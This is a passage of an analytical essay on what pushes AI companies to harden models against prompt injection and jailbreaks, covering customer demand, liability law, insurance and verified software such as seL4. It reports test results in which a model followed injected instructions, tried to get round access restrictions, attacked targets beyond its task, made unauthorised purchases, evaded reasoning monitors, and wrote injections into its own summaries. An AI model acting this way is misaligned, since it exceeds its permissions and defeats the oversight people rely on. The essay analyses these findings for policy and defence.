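The agents in this study ran on a small open model that failed about 90% of the time with no defence, so the results are weak evidence of how well Astra or Fable would do. The drawbacks of a stricter detector may be more relevant to large companies. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their original attacks, it stopped all of them but also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. Few customers would put up with that. The researchers also hadn't yet let an attacker adapt to the retrained detector.

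### Whether customers hold back

In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when a task didn't require an account, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad commands such as asking the agent to deal with all their email. People who follow this advice are safer but get less out of the agent. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan it was reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

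Companies have since given agents more freedom. In mid-August 2026, Auto Mode became the default in Claude Code, so programmers approve fewer actions themselves. In September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents it describes as "built to handle everything". The companies would probably have been more cautious if many buyers had been refusing agents because of prompt injection. They might also say that better resistance made the extra freedom safe, which the fall in attack rates partly supports.

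The market for security companies such as PromptArmor and Swept AI shows that some buyers want more protection. But there seem to be no good public figures on how many customers have delayed using agents, restricted them or paid more for safer ones.

There is also little evidence of losses. Deep and colleagues cite two cases from 2023 in which people got Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI to reveal their hidden instructions. This embarrassed the companies, but customers lost nothing. They also mention a 2026 leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, but don't show that prompt injection caused it. The resignation letter and vending machine cases were both tests. Actual losses could be larger than those publicly reported, since some victims never notice.

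OpenAI therefore seems to have spent heavily on GPT-Red more to prepare for future losses than because customers were leaving. That supports the optimists, since the company acted before a disaster forced it to. But customers are buying its agents even though they still fall short of the adversarial-grade standard. If thefts stay rare or invisible, OpenAI will have less reason to pay for the next improvement, though insurers' rules for agents could maintain some pressure.

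### Whether the work protects anyone else

If defences against prompt injection also stopped jailbreaks, customers would in effect be paying to protect other people too, and independent funders would have less to add. Work on the two problems does overlap to some extent. OpenAI presented GPT-Red in July as a tool against prompt injection, and by September the company was also using it to write jailbreaks for testing Astra. Once a company has paid for an automated attacker to help protect its customers, it can adapt that attacker for other purposes fairly cheaply.

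Protection against prompt injection may not carry over so easily to jailbreaks. A model can resist prompt injection by learning whose instructions to follow, but in a jailbreak the instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so it has to judge whether the request is dangerous. CaMeL has the same limit because it trusts the user's request, and it would carry out a criminal's plan like any other.

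GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that a model can resist the attacks it was trained against and still fail against skilled people. OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red and reported that it failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's rules. Yet the UK AI Security Institute's experts jailbroke it in every round of their tests. The experts were a different kind of opponent from GPT-Red, and Sol might have done even worse without the training.

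Sol also misbehaved when no outsider was attacking it. OpenAI compared it with Astra in several tests, all without the full safeguards that customers get:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
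| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates are much higher than in normal use. The message board test closely resembles prompt injection, yet Sol still followed the instructions about half the time, so its training hadn't carried over well even to a similar problem. Astra did far better on all four tests. But OpenAI had also changed much of the rest of its training, including the text it first learned from and how its behaviour was graded, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from work on prompt injection. When testers told the models to evade monitors that read their reasoning, Astra was better at it than Sol, so not every kind of safety improved.

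A model can write instructions that mislead itself. When an agent runs short of space for text, it summarises its work and continues from the summary. OpenAI reported that some models in training had put prompt injections into these summaries, a finding to which the programmer Simon Willison drew attention. Training a model to distrust outsiders may give little protection against these injections, because the agent has to rely on its own summary to continue the task.

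Limits on an agent's access are more likely to help with misbehaviour. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whether it is prompted by a stranger's email or by the model's own bad judgement. CaMeL would give only partial protection, because a misbehaving planner could write a harmful program. The software would still check each step of that program against the security rules.

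A company could test how much training against prompt injection also reduces jailbreaks and other misbehaviour by training two copies of one model. One copy would be trained to resist injection and the other would get the same amount of ordinary training, with no other safety work on either. Outside experts who didn't know which copy was which would try to jailbreak both, and testers would check both for misbehaviour using tests the company hadn't used in training. If the true jailbreak rates were 10% and 5%, the experts would need about 430 independent attempts on each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The time they took to find a universal jailbreak would be just as informative. If it took days for the injection-trained copy and hours for the other, commercial spending on agents would also be protecting third parties. If it took hours for both, someone would still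 have to fund that protection separately.

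## Liability law and insurance

Courts can make an AI company pay for harm to people other than its customers, and insurers can charge careless companies more. Both could push companies to make their AI more robust than customers demand. So far, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits over injuries to chatbot users. Legal pressure is weaker when a criminal uses the AI to cause the harm, and it nearly disappears when the damages would far exceed what the company could pay.

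### What the law treats as careless

American claims against AI companies mostly rely on negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and injured them as a result. Courts can judge reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A $2 million filter that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1% prevents $5 million in expected losses, so under this formula a company that leaves it out is negligent.

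The formula counts harm to everyone, so in principle it requires as much protection as is best for society. But the claimant has to name the missing precaution and show that it would have worked, which is hard for an outsider. A safety certificate will almost never settle the question by itself, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents whose lead author works for an insurance start-up.

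Courts treat competitors' practices as evidence of reasonable care, but a company can still be liable if it does as much as they do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the crews of two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though carrying a radio was not yet the custom, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

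Negligence is easier to prove when a competitor already uses the missing precaution. A company that fails FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, for example, would struggle to persuade a court that the defences it lacked were impractical. Someone suing the best-protected developer would have to prove that a better defence was feasible even though nobody had built one. Negligence law therefore puts more pressure on companies that lag behind than on the leaders.

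Product liability depends on whether the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Chatbot cases are mostly about design and warnings. Some American courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is close to the product-grade standard. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which can require more than consumers expect.

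### Lawsuits by customers and families

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but California has since passed a law that stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Air Canada had to pay because it had offered the chatbot to customers, and the case didn't test the developer's liability.

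*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested a chatbot developer's liability. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that reasoning.

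The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI* doesn't seem to have reached a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes a group of similar cases in a San Francisco court, where it was still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Many more claims have followed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law, which represents families and users, announced three negligence suits. Some of the newer cases concern wrong answers. Parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A pastor in Florida says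 that its advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products before any court had found them liable. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued it, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Regulators and the press were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. But Character.AI removed a feature its young users clearly wanted, which is good evidence that outside pressure can lead a company to protect users more than customer demand would.

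### When someone else commits the crime

A developer has a stronger defence if a user deliberately hurts somebody else. A woman suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

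Under American law, a crime can relieve a careless company of liability for the harm to the victim. It is less likely to do so if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the missing precaution was meant to prevent that sort of crime. AI developers publish long reports on how criminals might misuse their models, so they would struggle to argue that misuse in general is unforeseeable. They can still argue that they knew nothing about a particular attacker.

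This defence is weaker for a company that monitors its users. The survivors and families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge killings can cite the fact that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier. A company that had not monitored its users would have known less and might face less liability. Trout and colleagues describe a related problem in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes suppress the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

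Victims must also show that the model made a difference. In an earlier example, an attacker had a 10% chance of completing a project with the best model and a 6% chance with one that was easy to jailbreak. If the attacker used the best model and succeeded, there is only a 40% chance that they would have failed with the weaker one. American civil courts normally require more than 50%, so the victims would lose. A company can therefore have a defence in court because a less careful competitor's model was easy to jailbreak.

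### The EU's revised directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or certain losses of data can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, though they must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

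A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it still controls the software. These rules are stricter about attackers than American law, because a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage.

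It is unclear whether a European court would treat a jailbreak as a defect. No model resists every jailbreak, so a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect that level of resistance. That argument would be weak if the attacker had used a published method that competing models already resist.

The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company can't claim when an attacker breaks into its servers. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may shield the makers of some downloadable models from liability. National governments have to write the directive into their own laws, and Austria's bill had not reached parliament five days before the deadline.

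The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove. The MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again in an interview (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Commission president's centrist allies disagree about whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

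### How an insurer can raise standards

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares the ways insurers can counter this problem with the powers of a regulator. An insurer can inspect a company before selling it a policy, charge safer companies less, require particular safeguards, leave part of each loss with the company, and refuse to pay if the company breaks the policy's conditions.

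Suppose an AI agent performs a million tasks a year, attackers hijack it once in 500,000 tasks, and each hijacking costs $100,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the insurer needs 20% of the premium for costs and profit, it will charge $250,000. A defence that halves the number of hijackings should cut the premium by $125,000, so the customer has a reason to spend up to that amount on it each year. If the insurer charges everyone $250,000 regardless of their defences, the customer saves nothing on its premium by adding the defence.

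Insurers have raised standards in this way before. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Passing its tests became a common condition of insurance, and building codes later required it for some products.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

For several years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses simply because they didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", a term that Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares with the "silent cyber" cover of 20 years ago. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard American policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026:

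| Form | What it excludes when the loss arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under cover for products and completed work |

By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. No admitted insurance product, meaning one sold with state regulators' approval, replaced the lost cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

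An AI exclusion applies equally to careful and careless customers, so it doesn't reward better safeguards. But the customer has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives a large company more reason to be careful than it had when policies covered AI losses without mentioning them. A small company may go bankrupt instead and leave its victims unpaid. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

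A few companies sell insurance policies written for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured sellers who promise that an AI system will reach a stated level of performance. Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay for losses when a model performs far below its initial measured level. These policies reward sellers for keeping their promises, but a model that was easy to jailbreak from the start and remains so has not fallen below its promised or measured performance.

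The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own safety standard. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). One of its policies covers ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, against financial losses from hallucinations and leaked data (TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026). Trout and colleagues put the maximum coverage under current standalone AI policies at $50 million.

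### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, which existing certificates leave out. The standard also prescribes safeguards against hallucination, such as checking answers against source documents and showing users the citations. An agent must also reach minimum scores in outside tests, which testers repeat every quarter. Of the four AI standards that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires a minimum score.

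Anderson objected to the Common Criteria because vendors chose and paid a lenient evaluator. An insurer has more reason to be strict, because it pays if a certified product fails. That reason is weaker if the company granting the certificate passes most of the losses to other insurers. Traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, and it is unclear how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself.

AIUC-1 sets requirements for businesses that build or use agents, but not for the companies that supply the underlying models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in those models for now, because one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. This exclusion would remove insurers' main reason to press model developers for better protection. Developers could still face some pressure if agents built on a more resistant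 model passed the tests more easily, since agent builders would then prefer that model.

### Whether premiums follow test results

There seems to be no public evidence that AI insurance premiums depend on measured robustness. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on test scores, and suggest larger discounts for defences like CaMeL than for detectors that a clever attacker can fool. As precedents, they cite nuclear insurers, which have varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers, which offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

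*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) shows why charging all customers the same price for insurance could fail. In its analysis, customers using agents for document processing and web tasks subsidised those using them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. The safer customers then left, leaving only the riskier ones to share the cost. The paper proposes setting prices from audited records of what each agent did.

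The record of cyber insurance is moderately encouraging. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The insurers' requirements may have helped, but companies that buy insurance may already have been more careful. Many researchers doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm much, partly because insured companies may be more attractive targets for extortion.

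AI insurers could publish what similar customers pay, which would settle whether insurance encourages companies to protect their agents against attacks. If an agent that falls for 10% of test attacks costs no more to insure than one that falls for 1%, insurance gives the weaker agent's owner no reason to fix it.

### A trillion-dollar accident

As Shavell showed, these incentives fail for the largest harms because nobody can pay more than they own. Take a company worth $50 billion whose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. The company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $50 million a year, or 5% of the social cost. If its victims had a 50% chance of winning in court, the figure would be $25 million.

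Now suppose the company could halve the risk by spending $100 million a year. Society would save $500 million, but the company's expected liability would fall by only $25 million, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend the money. An insurer that had sold it a $50 million policy would gain even less, since its expected loss would fall only from $50,000 a year to $25,000.

### Punitive damages for near misses

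The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so companies would pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens.

In the example, the company's liability falls $950 million short of the social cost each year. If 100 near misses reach court for every catastrophe, a near miss will reach court about every ten years. Closing the gap would then take punitive damages of $9.5 billion per case, which a company worth $50 billion could pay.

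An American court would probably not award so much. If a near miss caused $10 million in actual harm, the punitive damages would be 950 times as large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the actual harm would be constitutional. At nine times the harm, the company would pay $90 million per near miss, or $9 million a year on average. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the constitutional problem and expresses doubt that such an indirect and unpredictable penalty would make companies more careful.

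The proposal depends on near misses being common and on their injuring someone who then sues. If only one near miss occurred for every catastrophe, the damages in that case would have to be $950 billion. A researcher who reports a dangerous jailbreak before anyone uses it has usually suffered no loss, so the clearest warnings might never lead to a lawsuit.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

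A government could instead require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. If the company in the example had to carry $20 billion of cover in addition to its own $50 billion, the expected payment to victims would rise from $50 million to $70 million a year, which is still only 7% of the social cost. The insurer might do more good by having its engineers inspect the company and refusing to cover it until it fixed its weaknesses.

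Trout argues that insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already give companies reasons to avoid ordinary product accidents. But developers probably won't buy such cover voluntarily, so he recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. Each member would have a reason to check the others, since all would pay for one member's disaster. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because that would bring in no outside money or scrutiny.

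The American nuclear industry already has a similar arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and the nuclear companies together cover the next $13 billion or so. The government is responsible for the rest. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on this model to propose making AI developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a fixed cap, and requiring them to carry insurance.

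A cap as low as the nuclear industry's $13.5 billion would reduce the AI company's expected liability to at most $13.5 million, about a quarter of what it faces with no special law. The 2024 proposal avoids this by setting the cap well above what the company could pay. A $200 billion cap would raise the expected payment to $200 million, but Trout and colleagues think losses in the low tens of billions would already strain private insurers. Governments would have to provide most of the cover.

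A government providing that cover could charge for it. A fee of $950 million a year would make the company in the example bear the whole expected cost, and a company worth $50 billion could probably afford it. But the risk is hard to estimate. If officials thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, they would charge only $95 million. Nuclear insurers learned to judge the risk of rare accidents fairly well by sending engineers to inspect reactors, but reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

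### How far the pressure reaches

Courts have the most influence over AI companies when a chatbot injures its user. The victim is easy to identify and often has the conversation as evidence, and no criminal shares the blame. Liability may therefore improve medical advice and protection for teenagers even where customers don't demand improvements. It does less to reduce chatbots' false citations in court filings, since judges have mostly punished the lawyers who submitted them.

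When an attacker hijacks an agent, the loss is usually financial, and companies can use contracts to make the customer bear it. JPMorgan does this with losses caused by a customer's own AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The EU directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help. Insurance is more promising because the losses are small enough to insure and testers can measure how often attacks succeed.

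Jailbreaks are harder for both courts and insurers to handle. A hospital company couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a cyberattack, although an injured patient might have a claim. An American victim would have to overcome the arguments that the attacker committed the crime and that other models could have given the same help. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

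A developer that fears a $5 billion judgment has a reason to prevent the attack that would cause it. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so one worth $50 billion has as much to lose from a $100 billion accident as from a $1 trillion one.

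## Government-funded high-assurance software

When neither customers nor courts make a company protect strangers, a government can pay for the protection. The United States has tried this with software since the 1980s. The maker of one early project cancelled it for lack of buyers. A later project produced a helicopter that kept flying safely while attackers controlled part of its computer.

### What high assurance means

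According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), the American military began to worry about computer security when time-sharing systems appeared in the 1960s. These systems let many people use one machine, and agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share it without seeing each other's secrets. Ordinary file permissions weren't enough, because a malicious program run by a general could copy a secret file to a place where a clerk could read it. The system needed rules, which engineers call mandatory controls, that would block the copy whatever the program tried to do.

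In August 1983 the US government published the Orange Book, which set criteria for judging commercial products against this need. Its classes, from lowest to highest, were D (minimal protection), C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Class C2 required features such as logins, file permissions and records of who did what, and B1 added mandatory access controls. Class A1, called "Verified Design", required much stronger evidence that the controls worked. The vendor had to write a formal specification, which describes a system's behaviour mathematically. It then had to show that this design met the security policy and give evidence that the code followed the design. Government evaluators checked the result.

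A1 did not require a mathematical proof about the code itself. Early drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class that did, but the published version moved it to a speculative section. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that later replaced the Orange Book, also doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code, even at its top level, EAL7.

### A standard with few buyers

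The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to begin at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the really secure systems at B2 and above, as Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts. Few vendors got that far:

| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Some products went through more than one evaluation, so the number of distinct secure systems was even smaller.

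Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker, spent much of the 1980s trying to reach A1. Its security kernel for VAX computers let several operating systems run on one machine while keeping them apart. Digital also designed features into its next processor, the Alpha, to support such software. But in 1990 it cancelled the A1 evaluation because the market was too small. Lipner, who helped lead the project, calls it the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor. IBM also built a version of the Xenix operating system for the lower B2 level, but then stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy.

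The government had also asked for a kind of security that few people wanted. The US Naval Research Laboratory tested an email system built on the mandatory rules and found it almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting some programs from the rules, but this weakened the mathematical argument that they were secure. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers wouldn't use mandatory controls.

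The government then lowered its aim. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations rose sharply, to 17 in 1994, and most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2. Lipner considers it an open question whether the vendors would have added the same features anyway. If so, displacement was high for the C2 systems, where the Orange Book succeeded, and low only for the very secure systems that hardly anyone bought.

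Some vendors' products fell short of even C2. IBM's security product RACF received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it didn't guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much, though a competing product included it and received a C2 rating.

Independent evaluators demanded design documents that the Orange Book didn't clearly require at the lower classes, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers never used. In the late 1990s, outside researchers began finding flaws in commercial software, and products that had passed evaluation resisted attack no better than the rest. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) adds that the commercial laboratories doing Common Criteria evaluations rarely lose their licences, which supports Anderson's complaint about lenient evaluators.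 In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good overall, partly because it led researchers and vendors to pursue unproductive approaches. As a former vendor, he isn't neutral, but his figures on the number of evaluations support his claim that demand was lacking.

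### What researchers proved about seL4

The strongest evidence that high assurance is possible is seL4, a very small kernel built by researchers at NICTA, a centre funded by the Australian government. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine everything else. The researchers proved that seL4's code did what its specification described.

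They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation should do, the executable specification gives the detailed design, and the C code is the program itself. Klein (2009) describes a proof in two steps. The first shows that the design can never do anything the abstract specification doesn't allow, and the second shows the same for the code and the design. If B stands for the set of things each version can do, then

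B(code) ⊆ B(design) ⊆ B(specification).

The code therefore can't do anything the specification rules out. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and can't be exploited through a buffer overflow, a common way of taking over a program. People wrote the proof using a computer program that checked every step.

The proof places no limits on what users' programs try to do, so it covers malicious ones. Unlike a security test, it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, if its assumptions hold. That is as close as any software has come to the adversarial-grade standard.

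In 2009 the researchers assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which turns C code into instructions for the processor, made no mistakes. Their proof also left out the code that starts the kernel and some parts written in assembly language. It covered 7,500 of about 8,700 lines of C, according to the research group, Trustworthy Systems. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the researchers had since checked the compiled program directly, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. They had also proved that the kernel enforces access rules and can keep one program's data secret from another. They still had to trust the hardware, the start-up code, the assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches. The secrecy proof doesn't cover an attacker who learns secrets by measuring how long operations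 take.

A proof that code meets its specification can't show that the specification describes what people want. If the specification allows something dangerous, the code can do it.

Student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another processor uncovered 16 defects in its C code before the main proof work on that code began. The proof found another 144 that testing had missed. Many were simple typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

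### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues recorded how much work each part took:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the code matches the specification | 11 |
| Later proofs about access rules and secrecy | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program | 2 |

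The first four rows add up to 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. For 8,700 lines that is about $3.1 million. The researchers estimated that they could repeat the work on a similar kernel for $127 a line, because the tools and methods now existed. Industry's rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, was $1,000 a line for weaker evidence. (The 2009 paper gave this as $10,000 a line, which the researchers later corrected as a typing error.)

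Users lose little speed with seL4, so customers who dislike safeguards that get in their way would have little reason to object to it. Passing a message between programs, the most important operation in this type of kernel, took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the fastest unverified one. A partly verified kernel from the 1970s was about ten times slower because of the simplifications its proof needed.

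The proof makes the kernel harder to change. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three more days to verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The cost per line is also misleading for larger programs. At $127 a line, a system with 10 million lines would cost about $1.3 billion to write and verify. The actual cost would probably be higher, because many of the proved properties must hold across the whole program, and each new part can break properties that held before.

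### The helicopter test

The US military's research agency, DARPA, avoided this problem by verifying only the most important parts. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

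*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer. They first moved its existing software unchanged into a virtual machine running on seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the software into separate compartments that could communicate only through channels the designers had approved. Then they rewrote the most important parts, including communications and encryption, in a language that prevents many common errors. They left the camera software in its own compartment, running on ordinary Linux, and assumed that attackers would get into it.

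For the next test, the attackers received all the code and documentation and could use all the helicopter's external communications. They also started with full control of the camera's compartment, as though they had already broken in. They could not get out of the compartment, and the worst they could do was send false data to the mission management software, which checked the data it received. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack took over some subsystems but didn't affect the safety of the flight.

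Giving attackers a head start makes this result much more convincing than an ordinary test in which nobody breaks in. The result still comes from only one aircraft, and the account comes from people who helped build the system. The designers assumed that the encryption was sound and didn't try to prevent radio jamming. Much of the software had no proof of correctness, and the argument connecting the kernel's guarantees to the safety of the whole helicopter was partly informal.

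The method works when a system is safe as long as its compartments stay separate, but it helps much less when safety depends on a large, complicated component making good decisions.

### How much reached the market

By 2018 seL4 was in use in aerospace, self-flying aircraft and connected devices, and CompCert, a verified C compiler, had become a commercial product. The Orange Book's legacy is smaller. Lipner found that in 2014 only one of its high-security systems was still on sale, an updated version of SCOMP. Two better-known systems, Oracle's Trusted Solaris and Red Hat's version of Linux, included mandatory controls, but few customers outside specialised national security work seemed to use them.

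Some companies now pay for this kind of work themselves. Amazon employs Byron Cook, a leading specialist in proving properties of software, as a vice president. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* credits him with a major contribution to the security of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon would lose customers if one of them could read another's data, which gives it a commercial motive that Digital never had from its own customers. Public money still mattered, because the early research took many years to produce anything a company could use.

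### What the successful projects had in common

The seL4 researchers started with a pilot project in 2004 and finished the main proof in July 2009. The helicopter flew almost eight years later. A three-year grant would have paid for an unfinished proof, which is worth much less than a finished one.

They also kept the kernel tiny and wrote down exactly what it should do. A precise specification is useful only if somebody wants the property it describes, and the Orange Book's mandatory rules were precise but lacked that demand. DARPA avoided this mistake by starting with a real helicopter and a failure that everyone wanted to prevent.

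Publishing a standard also gives vendors a much weaker incentive than promising to buy. Suppose a secure operating system costs a vendor $50 million more to build than an ordinary one, and 200 government offices would each pay $100,000 extra for it. The vendor would lose $30 million. If the government promised in advance to buy 200 copies at $250,000 extra each, the vendor would break even. Digital had no comparable protection against weak demand, whereas DARPA paid directly for the helicopter work.

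### What nobody can specify about a language model

Protection against jailbreaks does not meet most of these conditions. A proof that a chatbot gives no dangerous help would need an exact definition of dangerous help, which nobody has. Whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is dangerous can depend on what the person already knows, has asked before and plans to do.

A developer could instead prove a measurable property, such as that no answer scoring above a certain threshold on a safety classifier ever reaches a user. But the proof would not cover dangerous answers that the classifier scored too low.

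Size is another obstacle. A large language model contains billions of numbers produced by training, not written by engineers to follow a design, and it has no equivalent of seL4's executable specification to check them against. Developers also replace or retrain their models every few months, which could invalidate a proof far more completely than the small feature that took the seL4 researchers a person-year.

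The software around a model is a much better candidate for verification than the model itself. A developer can treat the model as Boeing treated the camera, by assuming that an attacker controls it and limiting what it can reach. Engineers could verify the software that isolates a test environment, decides which files an agent may open, protects a model's weights from theft, or enforces the rules in agent designs such as CaMeL.

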